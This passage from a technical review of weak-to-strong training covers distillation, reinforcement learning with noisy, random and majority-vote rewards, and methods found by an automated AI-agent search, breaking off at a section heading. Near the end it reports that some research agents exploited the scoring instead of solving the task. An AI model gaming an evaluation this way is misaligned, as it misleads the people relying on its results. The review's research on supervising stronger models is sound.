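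*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar difference but adds it to the predictions of the student's original model to create a better teacher for the student to imitate. The weak model was a 4B model that averaged 48.8% on four mathematics tests after reinforcement learning. An 8B student that started at 17.0% reached 45.7% by fine-tuning on the weak model's solutions, 46.5% by ordinary distillation and 51.8% with the difference, which was the only method that took it past the weak model.

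Yu and colleagues also examined which tokens the difference favours most, which is relevant to the question of form. Planning steps made up 15.7% of the most favoured tokens but 8.6% of all tokens, while calculations made up 24.0% of the most favoured tokens but 40.7% of all tokens. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly changed how the weak model organizes a solution. However, the difference between a 4B and a 0.6B model, neither specially trained, showed a similar but weaker pattern. The analysis also covers only the training signal, not what the student learned from it.

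That second difference raised the student's mathematics average from 17.0% to 23.0% without an answer key, even though both weak models were less accurate than the student.

Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, compared these methods on one competition test and two kinds of logic puzzle, with 4B teachers and 8B students. The scores are averaged over five points during training, which favours methods that learn quickly.

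| Training of the 8B student | Average score | Correct answers needed for the student's questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.21 | No |
| Difference as reward (Feng and colleagues) | 37.81 | No |
| Direct reinforcement learning | 45.44 | Yes |
| Teacher's correct solutions (Yuan and colleagues) | 48.64 | Yes |
| Difference added to the student's model (Yu and colleagues) | 49.22 | No |
| Reinforcement learning guided by the difference (Park and colleagues) | 60.81 | Yes |

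Feng and colleagues' method scored below both direct reinforcement learning and the teachers' average of 44.00 here. Park and colleagues used the settings from the original experiments, but Feng and colleagues warn that the best settings depend on the pair of models. The method's reward is also unreliable on text to which both copies of the weak model assign low probability.

Park and colleagues' own method is ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers, except that it enlarges the part of each update that lies along the direction of the weak model's change. The weak model can therefore speed up learning, but the method still needs an answer key.

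An earlier method also learns from the difference between two versions of a model. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Language Model's Reasoning Abilities with Weak Supervision*, fine-tuned LLaMA2-13b on puzzles with human explanations. The original and fine-tuned models then both explained their answers to new puzzles. The fine-tuned model discarded pairs in which it did not rate its own explanation as more relevant and coherent, and DPO trained it to prefer its own explanations in the rest. Accuracy rose from 17.33% to 28.11% after one round and 37.82% after two. Without the filtering, accuracy stayed near 18%, so it was not enough to assume that the fine-tuned model always reasons better.

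### Choosing labels for individual steps

A correct final answer can also hide a faulty step, as GPT-4o's check of Yang and colleagues' agreed solutions suggested. *DC-W2S* addresses this with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The questions ask whether suppressing one gene changes the activity of another, and in which direction. Experts can't label millions of reasoning steps, so the labels come from two automatic sources:

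- A language model judges each step under three different prompts.
- Three smaller models each continue the solution eight times from that step, and the step counts as good if enough continuations reach the correct final answer.

The majority of labellers decides each step's label. Two kinds of consensus are then used to estimate how far to trust it. Self-consensus is high when the labellers agree about the step itself, and neighbourhood consensus is high when they tend to agree about the 20 most similar steps. The two can differ, because a disputed step may resemble many steps whose labels are undisputed.

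The trained reward model chose the best of eight solutions to each question. The table shows its F1 score, which penalizes both missed effects and false alarms, on a type of cell absent from its training data:

| Labels on the step | Labels on similar steps | Trained on this group alone | Trained on this group and the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | 63.40 | – |
| Agree | Disagree | 60.56 | 64.16 |
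| Disagree | Agree | 57.52 | 64.66 |
| Disagree | Disagree | 52.40 | 64.23 |

Training on every label gave 64.0, and taking one solution without a reward model gave 53.2. The most trusted labels were nearly sufficient on their own, although they made up only about 62% of all labels. Disputed labels did poorly alone but added about one point when combined with trusted ones. The choice of disputed group made little difference, so the gain may have come from having more data. A sample of 100,000 solutions, balanced across the four groups, did about as well as all 351,000.

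The ranking of the groups did not hold on a second task, linking genetic variants to diseases. With one measure of similarity, the labels that failed both tests produced a better reward model than those that passed both (F1 of 89.46 against 86.08). Both sources of labels use the correct final answer, so the method needs an answer key, though not an expert to check the steps.

### When to filter by answer

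Filtering and training on written reasoning conflict most when the weak model reasons well but often makes a mistake at the end. The filter then removes useful solutions, mostly to hard problems. This loss matters more when few solutions remain after filtering, as on MATH. There is little conflict when the weak model is very weak, because training on its unfiltered solutions did more harm than good.

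The two approaches can also be combined, as in Stage I, which trains on full solutions to the questions on which both models agree. Another option, similar to Zhou and colleagues' two-step training, is to train first on all the solutions, so that the student learns their form, and then on those on which the models agree. Yuan and colleagues did not test filtering by agreement, so it is unknown how much of the benefit of their answer key it would provide.

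## Reinforcement learning experiments with unreliable answer labels

In reinforcement learning on answer rewards, the strong model receives a reward when one of its own solutions ends in the weak model's answer, which serves as the label. It isn't trained on the weak model's written solutions, so it can't copy their faulty steps. A wrong label reinforces a wrong answer only if one of the strong model's own solutions reaches that answer, whereas fine-tuning on a wrong solution makes that solution more likely even if the strong model would never have written it.

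### What a wrong label does in GRPO

Most of these experiments use GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, which scores each solution against the model's other solutions to the same question. The model samples K solutions, and solution i gets a reward r_i of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Its advantage is:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the K rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

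In the roommates problem, the correct answer is 25 and the weak model answered 15. Suppose the strong model samples eight solutions and the label is 15. If no solution ends in 15, every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the question has no effect on the model's preferences among answers. If two solutions end in 15, μ is 0.25 and σ is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43:

Advantage of the two solutions ending in 15: (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ +1.73

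Advantage of the other six: (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ −0.58

Training then reinforces the mistake and makes the other six solutions less likely, even if all six are correct. If only one solution matched the label, its advantage would be even larger, about 2.65.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026; not the Yang of the two-stage method) call a wrong label inactive if the model has no chance of producing it and active if it has some chance. A language model gives almost any answer some probability, so the practical difference is how often the label appears among the samples. A wrong answer with a probability of 5% appears at least once in eight samples about a third of the time, while one with a probability of 0.1% does so less than 1% of the time.

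This weakens the case for agreement filtering in reinforcement learning. Many of the wrong labels that the filter removes are answers the strong model rarely reaches, so they would have little effect on GRPO training anyway. The wrong labels that pass the filter are all active, because the strong model has just produced them. Filtering would still save computation and remove some active labels, but it should help less than it does in fine-tuning. This conclusion comes from the formula, not from an experiment.

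### Random errors and the model's own errors

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. An error is random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct. Suppose a program rewards a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and withholds the reward from a share ρ⁻ of correct ones. The average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong answer is then:

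J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If both shares are 20%, J is 0.6, so the learning signal still points the right way but has 60% of its full strength. In theory, learning slows as J shrinks, stops at zero and reverses below zero. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, which reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. But the theory doesn't fully explain why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

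A weak label's errors are not random in this sense, because the program rewards the same wrong answer every time. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) comes closer to this situation by using a model's own wrong answers as labels. It also describes a second check that these labels are wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of them were in fact correct, which would make training look more robust than it is. Average scores on five mathematics tests were 1.5 points lower than with correct labels when 10% of the labels were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. The results with random rewards below help to explain why a model loses surprisingly little when every label is wrong.

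### Replacing labels during training

Yang, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems from DAPO-Math, a set of mostly competition problems, with eight samples per problem. They replaced between 10% and 90% of the correct labels, using either a string the model was unlikely to write (inactive noise) or a wrong answer the model had just given (active noise).

When half the labels were wrong, the accuracy of the model's majority answer at first rose at about the same rate on correctly labelled and mislabelled questions. Later it kept rising on the correctly labelled questions but lagged on the mislabelled ones. Yang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the early rise to shared weights, because whatever the model learns from a correct label also changes how it solves other problems.

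Their theorem states when this should happen. It assumes that:

- The model initially gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong label.
- Updates that favour correct answers on correctly labelled questions also favour them, on average, on mislabelled ones. The number γ measures the strength of this effect and must be positive.
- The share of wrong labels is below a critical value, ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n), where G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled questions.
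- There are enough samples per question, the training steps are small, and GRPO's limits on each update play no part.

Under these assumptions, the correct answer's lead over the wrong label grows during early training with high probability. Above the critical value ρ_c, training favors the wrong labels. For example, ρ_c is one third if γ is 0.5 and the two average advantages are equal.

The first assumption excludes shared misconceptions. If a strong model answers the kiwi problem with the wrong total of 185 more often than the correct 190, it violates this assumption, and the theorem gives no reason to expect recovery.

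Online Label Refinement uses the early rise to correct labels. For the first five passes through the data, the model trains on the original labels while a program records its majority answer to each question and that answer's share of the eight samples. After that, the majority answer replaces the label if it meets two conditions:

- Its share has been rising. A straight line fitted to the recorded shares must have a slope above 0.05 per pass.
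- It is the same answer that has most often been the majority answer in the past.

Suppose the majority answer's share over six passes is 2/8, 3/8, 3/8, 4/8, 5/8 and 6/8. The slope is about 0.096, so the first condition holds. If the majority answer is now 25 and has been 25 in most passes, 25 replaces the weak label of 15. Otherwise the label stays 15. The rule can also introduce errors, since a rising and stable majority for 185 would overwrite a correct label of 190.

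The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, in percent. The untrained model scored 24.8.

| Share of wrong labels | Inactive, plain GRPO | Inactive, with refinement | Active, plain GRPO | Active, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

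At 50% inactive noise, refinement raised the average score from 36.1 to 44.9, about the same as when only 10% of the labels were wrong. At 50% active noise, more than 90% of the majority answers that met both conditions were correct. Dropping either condition lowered the share of correct answers from nearly 100% to about 80%.

The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. At 50% active noise, the average was 41.9 with the chosen slope threshold of 0.05, but only 35.4 at 0.025 and 36.8 at 0.075, compared with 35.5 without refinement. A peak this narrow suggests that the gain at 0.05 was partly luck. With half the labels wrong, refinement added only 0.3 to 1.2 points for the larger Qwen3-8B-Base and 0.7 to 1.1 points for a reasoning model based on Llama. Refinement still helped when Qwen3-4B-Base trained on 4,000 problems instead of 800, adding 3.6 points with active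 noise and 5.6 with inactive noise.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues also trained the same model without any labels, rewarding it for matching its own majority answer. It averaged 36.9, slightly more than with plain GRPO when half of the labels were correct. Labels of this quality therefore gave no measurable benefit over training without labels until refinement improved them.

These experiments used artificial noise rather than a weak teacher's errors. A real teacher's errors would be fixed in advance and more common on hard questions. They would probably fall between the two kinds of noise, since the strong model would never give some of the teacher's wrong answers but would often give others. In Yang, Ma and Liu's experiments, the weak and strong models gave the same answer on roughly 4% to 19% of the questions that both got wrong. This suggests that many wrong weak labels in mathematics would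 be close to inactive, although eight samples give more chances of a match than one.

### Why some models tolerate poor supervision

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models in three settings: few training problems, wrong labels, and rewards generated by the model itself. The models trained on mathematics, science or graph puzzles. The researchers used an answer key to keep only problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so the model was capable of answering every training problem correctly.

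In the first setting, as few as eight correctly labelled mathematics problems were enough for large improvements:

| Model | Step at which training reward saturated | Gain on MATH-500 by then (points) | Largest later gain (points) | Gain on a science test by then (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 | 3.9 |

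Saturation is the first step at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its maximum. The Llama model reached saturation on the eight problems in the fewest steps and improved least on new problems, which suggests that it memorized the answers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because part of the Qwen models' gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected form, while the Llama model had already learned to follow instructions.

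For the second setting, Rahman and colleagues replaced some labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, so these wrong labels are active by design. Most models did nearly as well with up to 30% wrong labels as with none. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% wrong labels, but Llama got worse on those subjects with 50% or more, as did Qwen on graph puzzles. Llama's training reward in mathematics rose almost as fast with many wrong labels as with few, so it learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

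These results look more favourable than those of Yang, Zhu and colleagues, whose model lost several points with just 10% active noise. The difference is partly due to the studies' different baselines. In both experiments, Qwen models trained with 70% wrong labels remained well above their starting accuracy. Rahman and colleagues also used more problems, 2,048 compared with 800.

To find out how the two model families differ, Rahman and colleagues had a language model judge whether the steps of each solution support its final answer, a property they call reasoning faithfulness. In mathematics, many of the Llama model's correct answers came after steps that didn't justify them. Its solutions were also more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety doesn't explain its failure.

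Faithfulness is a less general predictor than this result suggests. Nearly all models had high faithfulness in science, and Qwen and Llama were comparably faithful on graph puzzles. Only the variety among faithful solutions distinguished the better model in all three subjects, but with only two model families, many other differences between them could be responsible.

A further experiment tested the explanation by changing the model before reinforcement learning. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems, either with long written reasoning or with final solutions only. Some versions first went through additional pre-training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The results, by supervision setting, were:

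| Preparation | Eight problems | Model's own majority answer as label | 70% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final solutions only | No clear gain | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Written reasoning | Modest gain | Modest gain | No clear gain |
| Extra pre-training, final solutions only | No clear gain | No clear gain | Modest gain |
| Extra pre-training, written reasoning | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

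Training on written reasoning first also raised faithfulness and delayed saturation. This supports the idea that a model must be able to reason before unreliable rewards can help it. But the researchers kept only reasoning with correct final answers, so this preparation relied on tens of thousands of correct labels. Yuan and colleagues found that student models can learn from a weak model's reasoning even when its answers are wrong, which suggests that the preparation might need fewer correct labels. However, they didn't test reinforcement learning on weak labels after this training.

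### Rewarding the majority answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on its own majority answers instead of given labels. The model samples 64 solutions to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of those samples. Stage II of the two-stage method also relies on majority answers, but it collects them once, whereas TTRL's labels can change throughout training.

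Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the test questions without showing it the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Llama3.1-8B's score rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. On GPQA, the scores of the models in the main comparison changed by −1.4 to +4.9 points.

These gains are surprising because only 37% of the majority answers on AIME 2024 were correct at the start. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were still correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them didn't match the wrong label and correctly received no reward.

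High reward accuracy on a question doesn't mean that training on it moves the model towards the correct answer. Suppose 10 of 64 samples give the most common answer, which is wrong, 4 give the correct answer, and the other 50 give various other wrong answers. The reward is right for those 50 samples, or 78% of the total, but GRPO reinforces only the ten solutions with the most common wrong answer and makes the four correct ones less likely.

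Some of the improvement probably had little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest, so difficulty can't have been the main reason for its failures. Training on the easiest problems raised its accuracy at that level to 71.2% and shortened its average response from 2,339 tokens to 624. Before training, the model may often have failed to stop at its answer or to finish within the 3,072-token limit.

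### Collapse in long training

A model can earn the full majority-vote reward by giving the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward pushes the model towards the answer it was already most likely to give. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer is the majority answer.

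Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for longer. When it trained on problems from MATH or older AIME competitions, its best scores on other tests were about as high as with true labels. On the harder DAPO problems, accuracy also rose quickly at first but peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training on true labels kept improving the model. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

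The reward jumped as accuracy fell, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training when accuracy peaks, which requires a small set of questions with known answers. Rahman and colleagues saw a similar collapse after 500 steps with Qwen2.5-3B on science. Only their mathematics-specialized Qwen model benefited from majority voting without special preparation.

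Accuracy can also hide damage before a collapse. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models trained by majority vote lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, although average accuracy stayed level or rose. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an outside check by using a tool to verify solutions, so that a popular wrong answer doesn't gain votes from round to round. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

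Labels from a separate weak model have an advantage here because they don't change with the strong model. The strong model therefore can't raise its reward by making its own answers uniform, and it would get almost no reward for giving the same answer to every question. It can still learn the weak model's particular errors.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how much information a reward needs to contain. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with five kinds of reward. Before training, its accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4%.

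| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| Matching an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing (each solution has a 50% chance of a reward) | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama 3 and OLMo2 models, by contrast, generally gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct labels had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, while the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

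Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to the model's existing habit of writing Python code in its solutions. Before training, 65% of its solutions contained code, although it could not run the code. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. Random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, accounting for nearly half of the total gain. Starting every response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained model's accuracy to 64.4%, but lowered the accuracy of the Llama models.

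Random rewards should favour no answer on average, so something else must strengthen the habit. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved outside a set range. Suppose the range is 0.8 to 1.2 times the old probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, but it can fall to its lower limit of 0.72. Clipping therefore restrains decreases in the probability of likely tokens but not increases, so random updates tend to strengthen what the model already does. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared and results varied by chance from run to run.

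*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation, arguing that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is and doesn't supply a useful learning signal. Another possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. Only correct rewards brought stable gains on a new set of problems.

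*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome depended strongly on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came before the string. The prompt can therefore bring out ability even when the reward contains no information.

### Whether weak labels taught the model anything

An improvement after training on weak labels doesn't show that the labels contributed information. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards produced about 74% of the gain from correct labels (21.4 / 29.1), and deliberately wrong labels produced 83%. If a weak teacher's labels recovered three quarters of that gain, they would do barely better than random rewards.

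A fairer measure would start from the result with random rewards. Suppose weak labels raised this model's accuracy by 26.0 points. Measured from the untrained model, as is usual, that would be 26.0 / 29.1 ≈ 89% of the gain. Measured from the random-reward result, it would be (26.0 − 21.4) / (29.1 − 21.4) ≈ 60%.

By this standard, Uzunoğlu and colleagues' mathematics results are more convincing for their Llama student than for their Qwen3 students. Without a random-reward comparison, we cannot tell how much of the Qwen3 students' gain came from the labels. Labels do affect Qwen3 models to some extent. With 90% wrong labels, Yang, Zhu and colleagues' model scored 36.2 when the errors were inactive and 21.7 when they were active.

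This problem is less likely to affect Yang, Ma and Liu's results because they fine-tuned Llama models on written solutions. Their in-context learning score is also a baseline similar to the one with random rewards.

Burns and colleagues describe weak-to-strong training as bringing out ability the strong model already has, which is a legitimate aim. But when random rewards work nearly as well as labels, the supervisor has little influence over what the model learns. Random rewards strengthened code reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math because the model already tended to use it, and it happened to be useful. In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues warn that such gains need not reflect improved capability. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting results with random and format-only rewards, training more than one model family, and using test problems that appeared after the models' training data was collected.

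## An automated search for better methods and a trial on a production model

Human researchers devised all the methods described so far. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attempt to automate the search for better ones. Nine AI agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, proposed ideas, ran training experiments, and shared their findings and code. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data.

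The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The student had to predict which of two chatbot responses people had preferred. On this kind of task, the students in OpenAI's 2023 experiments closed only about 10% of the gap between teacher and ceiling, a share known as the PGR. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including training on all the weak labels and training on only the confident ones. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, with 800 hours of combined work and a cost of about $18,000.

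Wen and colleagues also prepared a mathematics task and a coding task, in which the model judges whether a given solution is correct. In all three tasks, the student therefore chooses between two options, whereas in Yang and colleagues' experiments it had to write a solution.

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs between 0.62 and 0.93, but not the one with the top score of 0.97. The three best of the five all compare the weak labels with something inside the strong model.

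### Agreement with a truth direction

The method that scored 0.93 begins with Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced as a way to find out what a model treats as true without using any labels. CCS presents each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No", so exactly one of the two statements is true. It records the model's internal activations for both and subtracts the average of each group, which keeps the search from simply detecting the word "Yes". A linear probe then gives the two statements probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimizes this loss, averaged over all questions:

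L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. For example, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 when p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, but 0.25 when both are 0.5.

Exchanging p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS alone doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In the 2022 tests, the researchers used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. Scored this way, CCS averaged 71.2% over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels.

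The agents' method uses the weak labels to settle the question, and then uses the probe to decide how far to trust each weak label:

1. Show the strong model each pair of responses in both orders, fit a CCS probe at every layer, and keep the layer with the lowest loss.
2. Choose the reading of the probe that agrees with the weak labels on most examples.
3. Give each example a weight. If the probe and the weak label agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, it is the lower one multiplied by a small number ε.
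4. Draw a new training set in which examples with high weights appear more often, and train the strong model on it for one pass.
5. Refine the trained model without labels, as described below.
6. Repeat everything with 16 random seeds and average the resulting models' predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones.

Suppose the weak teacher's confidence is 0.7, the probe's is 0.9, and ε is 0.1. If the teacher and the probe agree, the example's weight is 0.9. If they disagree, the weight is 0.07, so the example is about 13 times less likely to enter the new training set.

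The refinement in step 5 makes small random changes to the model's trainable weights and moves towards those that improve a score on 200 unlabelled training examples. The score rewards predictions that are confident and don't depend on the order of the responses. For example, a model that gives one response a probability of 0.9 when it comes first, and the other 0.2 when that one comes first, scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A model that gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The score penalizes a bias towards position but not every bias, since a model that always preferred the longer response would also be confident and consistent.

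The probe has a similar weakness, because truth is not the only property that separates a statement from its opposite. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and related methods on data with a more conspicuous feature than truth. In one test, the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. In another, CCS and nearly every other method labelled political statements by their leaning, even though the prompt asked whether they were factually correct. Canavan and colleagues point out that such failures can go unnoticed when nobody has correct labels to check against. They didn't test weak-to-strong methods.

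Comparing the probe with a weak teacher gives some protection against a probe that has found a feature unrelated to quality. Such a probe would probably agree with the weak labels only about half the time, and someone could notice this before training. The comparison gives no warning if the teacher relies on the same feature. For instance, both might favour long responses, and the method would then give the highest weights to their shared mistakes. With only two options, two wrong answers always match, so comparing answers can't expose these mistakes.

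### Estimating when the teacher is wrong

The second method, which scored 0.78, replaces each weak label with a probability that combines the teacher's choice with the strong model's own judgement.

The untrained strong model first compares responses A and B under several differently worded prompts and in both orders. For each comparison, the procedure records the margin log p(A) − log p(B), which measures how strongly the model favours A. It then combines the margins into a prior probability that A is better.

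The procedure then estimates, for each example, how likely the weak teacher is to choose A when A is better and when B is better. It calculates these probabilities from the teacher's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary between prompts, and whether the two models agree. Because the true answers aren't available, the procedure picks the settings that make the observed weak labels most probable.

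Bayes' rule combines the prior with the teacher's choice. Suppose the strong model gives A a probability of 0.7, but the teacher chooses B. On examples like this one, the teacher chooses B in 20% of cases where A is better and in 70% of cases where B is better. Then:

P(A is better) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.4

The new label leans slightly towards the teacher's choice. If the teacher had chosen A, the probability that A is better would have risen to 0.56 / 0.65 ≈ 0.86. Suppose instead that the teacher is close to guessing, choosing B in 45% of cases where A is better and in 55% of cases where B is better. Its choice of B would then lower the strong model's probability for A only from 0.7 to 0.66. The lower the teacher's estimated reliability on an example, the closer the label stays to the strong model's original probability.

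The strong model trains on these probabilities. Its predictions should have improved, and the procedure uses them to help re-estimate the teacher's error rates, then recalculates the labels. It does this twice.

The calculation treats the two models' judgements as independent evidence. If both prefer A because it is longer, the probability still rises from 0.7 to 0.86, although the teacher has only repeated the strong model's mistake. The estimated error rates can't fully correct for this, because they come from the outputs of the same two models. The method also applies Bayes' rule loosely. Together, the strong model's margin and whether the two models agree already reveal which response the teacher chose, so a strict calculation could not use both to predict that choice.

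### Labels that fit the strong model's representations

The method that scored 0.75 doesn't ask the strong model for an answer. It checks whether each weak label fits in with the labels of similar examples, where similarity depends on the strong model's internal representations. The score for an example is a weighted sum of four signals:

- Predictability: a simple classifier, trained on the representations and weak labels of other examples, predicts this example's weak label with high probability.
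- Smoothness: the example's nearest neighbours have the same weak label.
- Density: the example has close neighbours, so it isn't an outlier.
- Moderate confidence: the teacher is fairly sure of its choice but not certain. The signal is strongest when the teacher gives its choice a probability of about 0.89.

The student trains on the weak labels of the top-scoring half, with equal numbers from each class. Unlike a trust function, this method needs no labelled questions.

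The method relies on an idea from Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan's theory, that a wrong label is easier to correct when its neighbours have the right one. It tends to give such a label a low score and drop it before training. The method is less suited to errors that the teacher makes consistently. If the teacher always prefers longer responses and the strong model's representations reflect length, the teacher's wrong labels will be easy to predict and will match their neighbours, so they will score well.

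The agents' method is called "overlap density", but *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) had already used that term for the share of examples that combine an easy pattern with a hard one. In Oh and colleagues' theory, the strong model learns from examples like these. To find them, Shin and colleagues set aside the examples on which the weak model has low confidence, which presumably contain only hard patterns, and then look among the rest for examples whose representations are similar to those of the ones set aside. The agents' score doesn't include this comparison, so the evidence for Shin and colleagues' measure doesn't apply to it.

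### Weighting disagreements instead of discarding them

Agreement filtering drops every question on which the two models disagree. The agents' methods treat these cases differently:

| Method | What happens when the strong model's evidence contradicts the weak label | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Truth direction | The example stays, with a much lower weight | 0.93 |
| Bayes' rule | A probability between the two judgements replaces the label | 0.78 |
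| Fit with representations | The example gets a lower score and drops out if it falls in the bottom half | 0.75 |

Two other methods keep all the examples. The first, with a PGR of 0.68, trains for two passes on the half of the examples on which the teacher is most confident, then for three passes on all of them at half the learning rate. Zhou and colleagues used the opposite order. The second, with a PGR of 0.62, trains the strong model on each half of the weak labels to relabel the other half. It then uses how far the training loss falls on each example to identify the labels that are hardest to learn, and moves those labels towards 0.5.

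These scores don't show whether weighting works better than discarding, because none of the baselines was an agreement filter. Wen and colleagues also give no separate scores for the parts of the truth-direction method, so we don't know how much of its score comes from the label-free refinement and from averaging 16 models. If the strong ceiling comes from a single model, averaging alone could close some of the gap. If ε is small enough, the weighting hardly differs from a filter. A direct test would keep everything else fixed and compare ε = 0, which discards every disagreement, with larger values.

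### Transfer to mathematics and code

The score of 0.97 is probably too high. The agents could submit test predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so even honest agents would have favoured methods that happened to suit this test set. Agents also sometimes exploited the scoring instead of solving the task, and Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected this.

The tests on mathematics and code are better evidence. Wen and colleagues tested two methods that the agents had found on the chat task, allowing changes only to their settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human-tuned baseline's result. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code.

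Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the second method's heavy reliance on the strong model's judgements before training, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics. They don't name the two methods they transferred, but this description fits the method based on Bayes' rule. Agreement filtering would also work poorly if the strong model's own judgements were poor.

### The trial with Claude Sonnet 4

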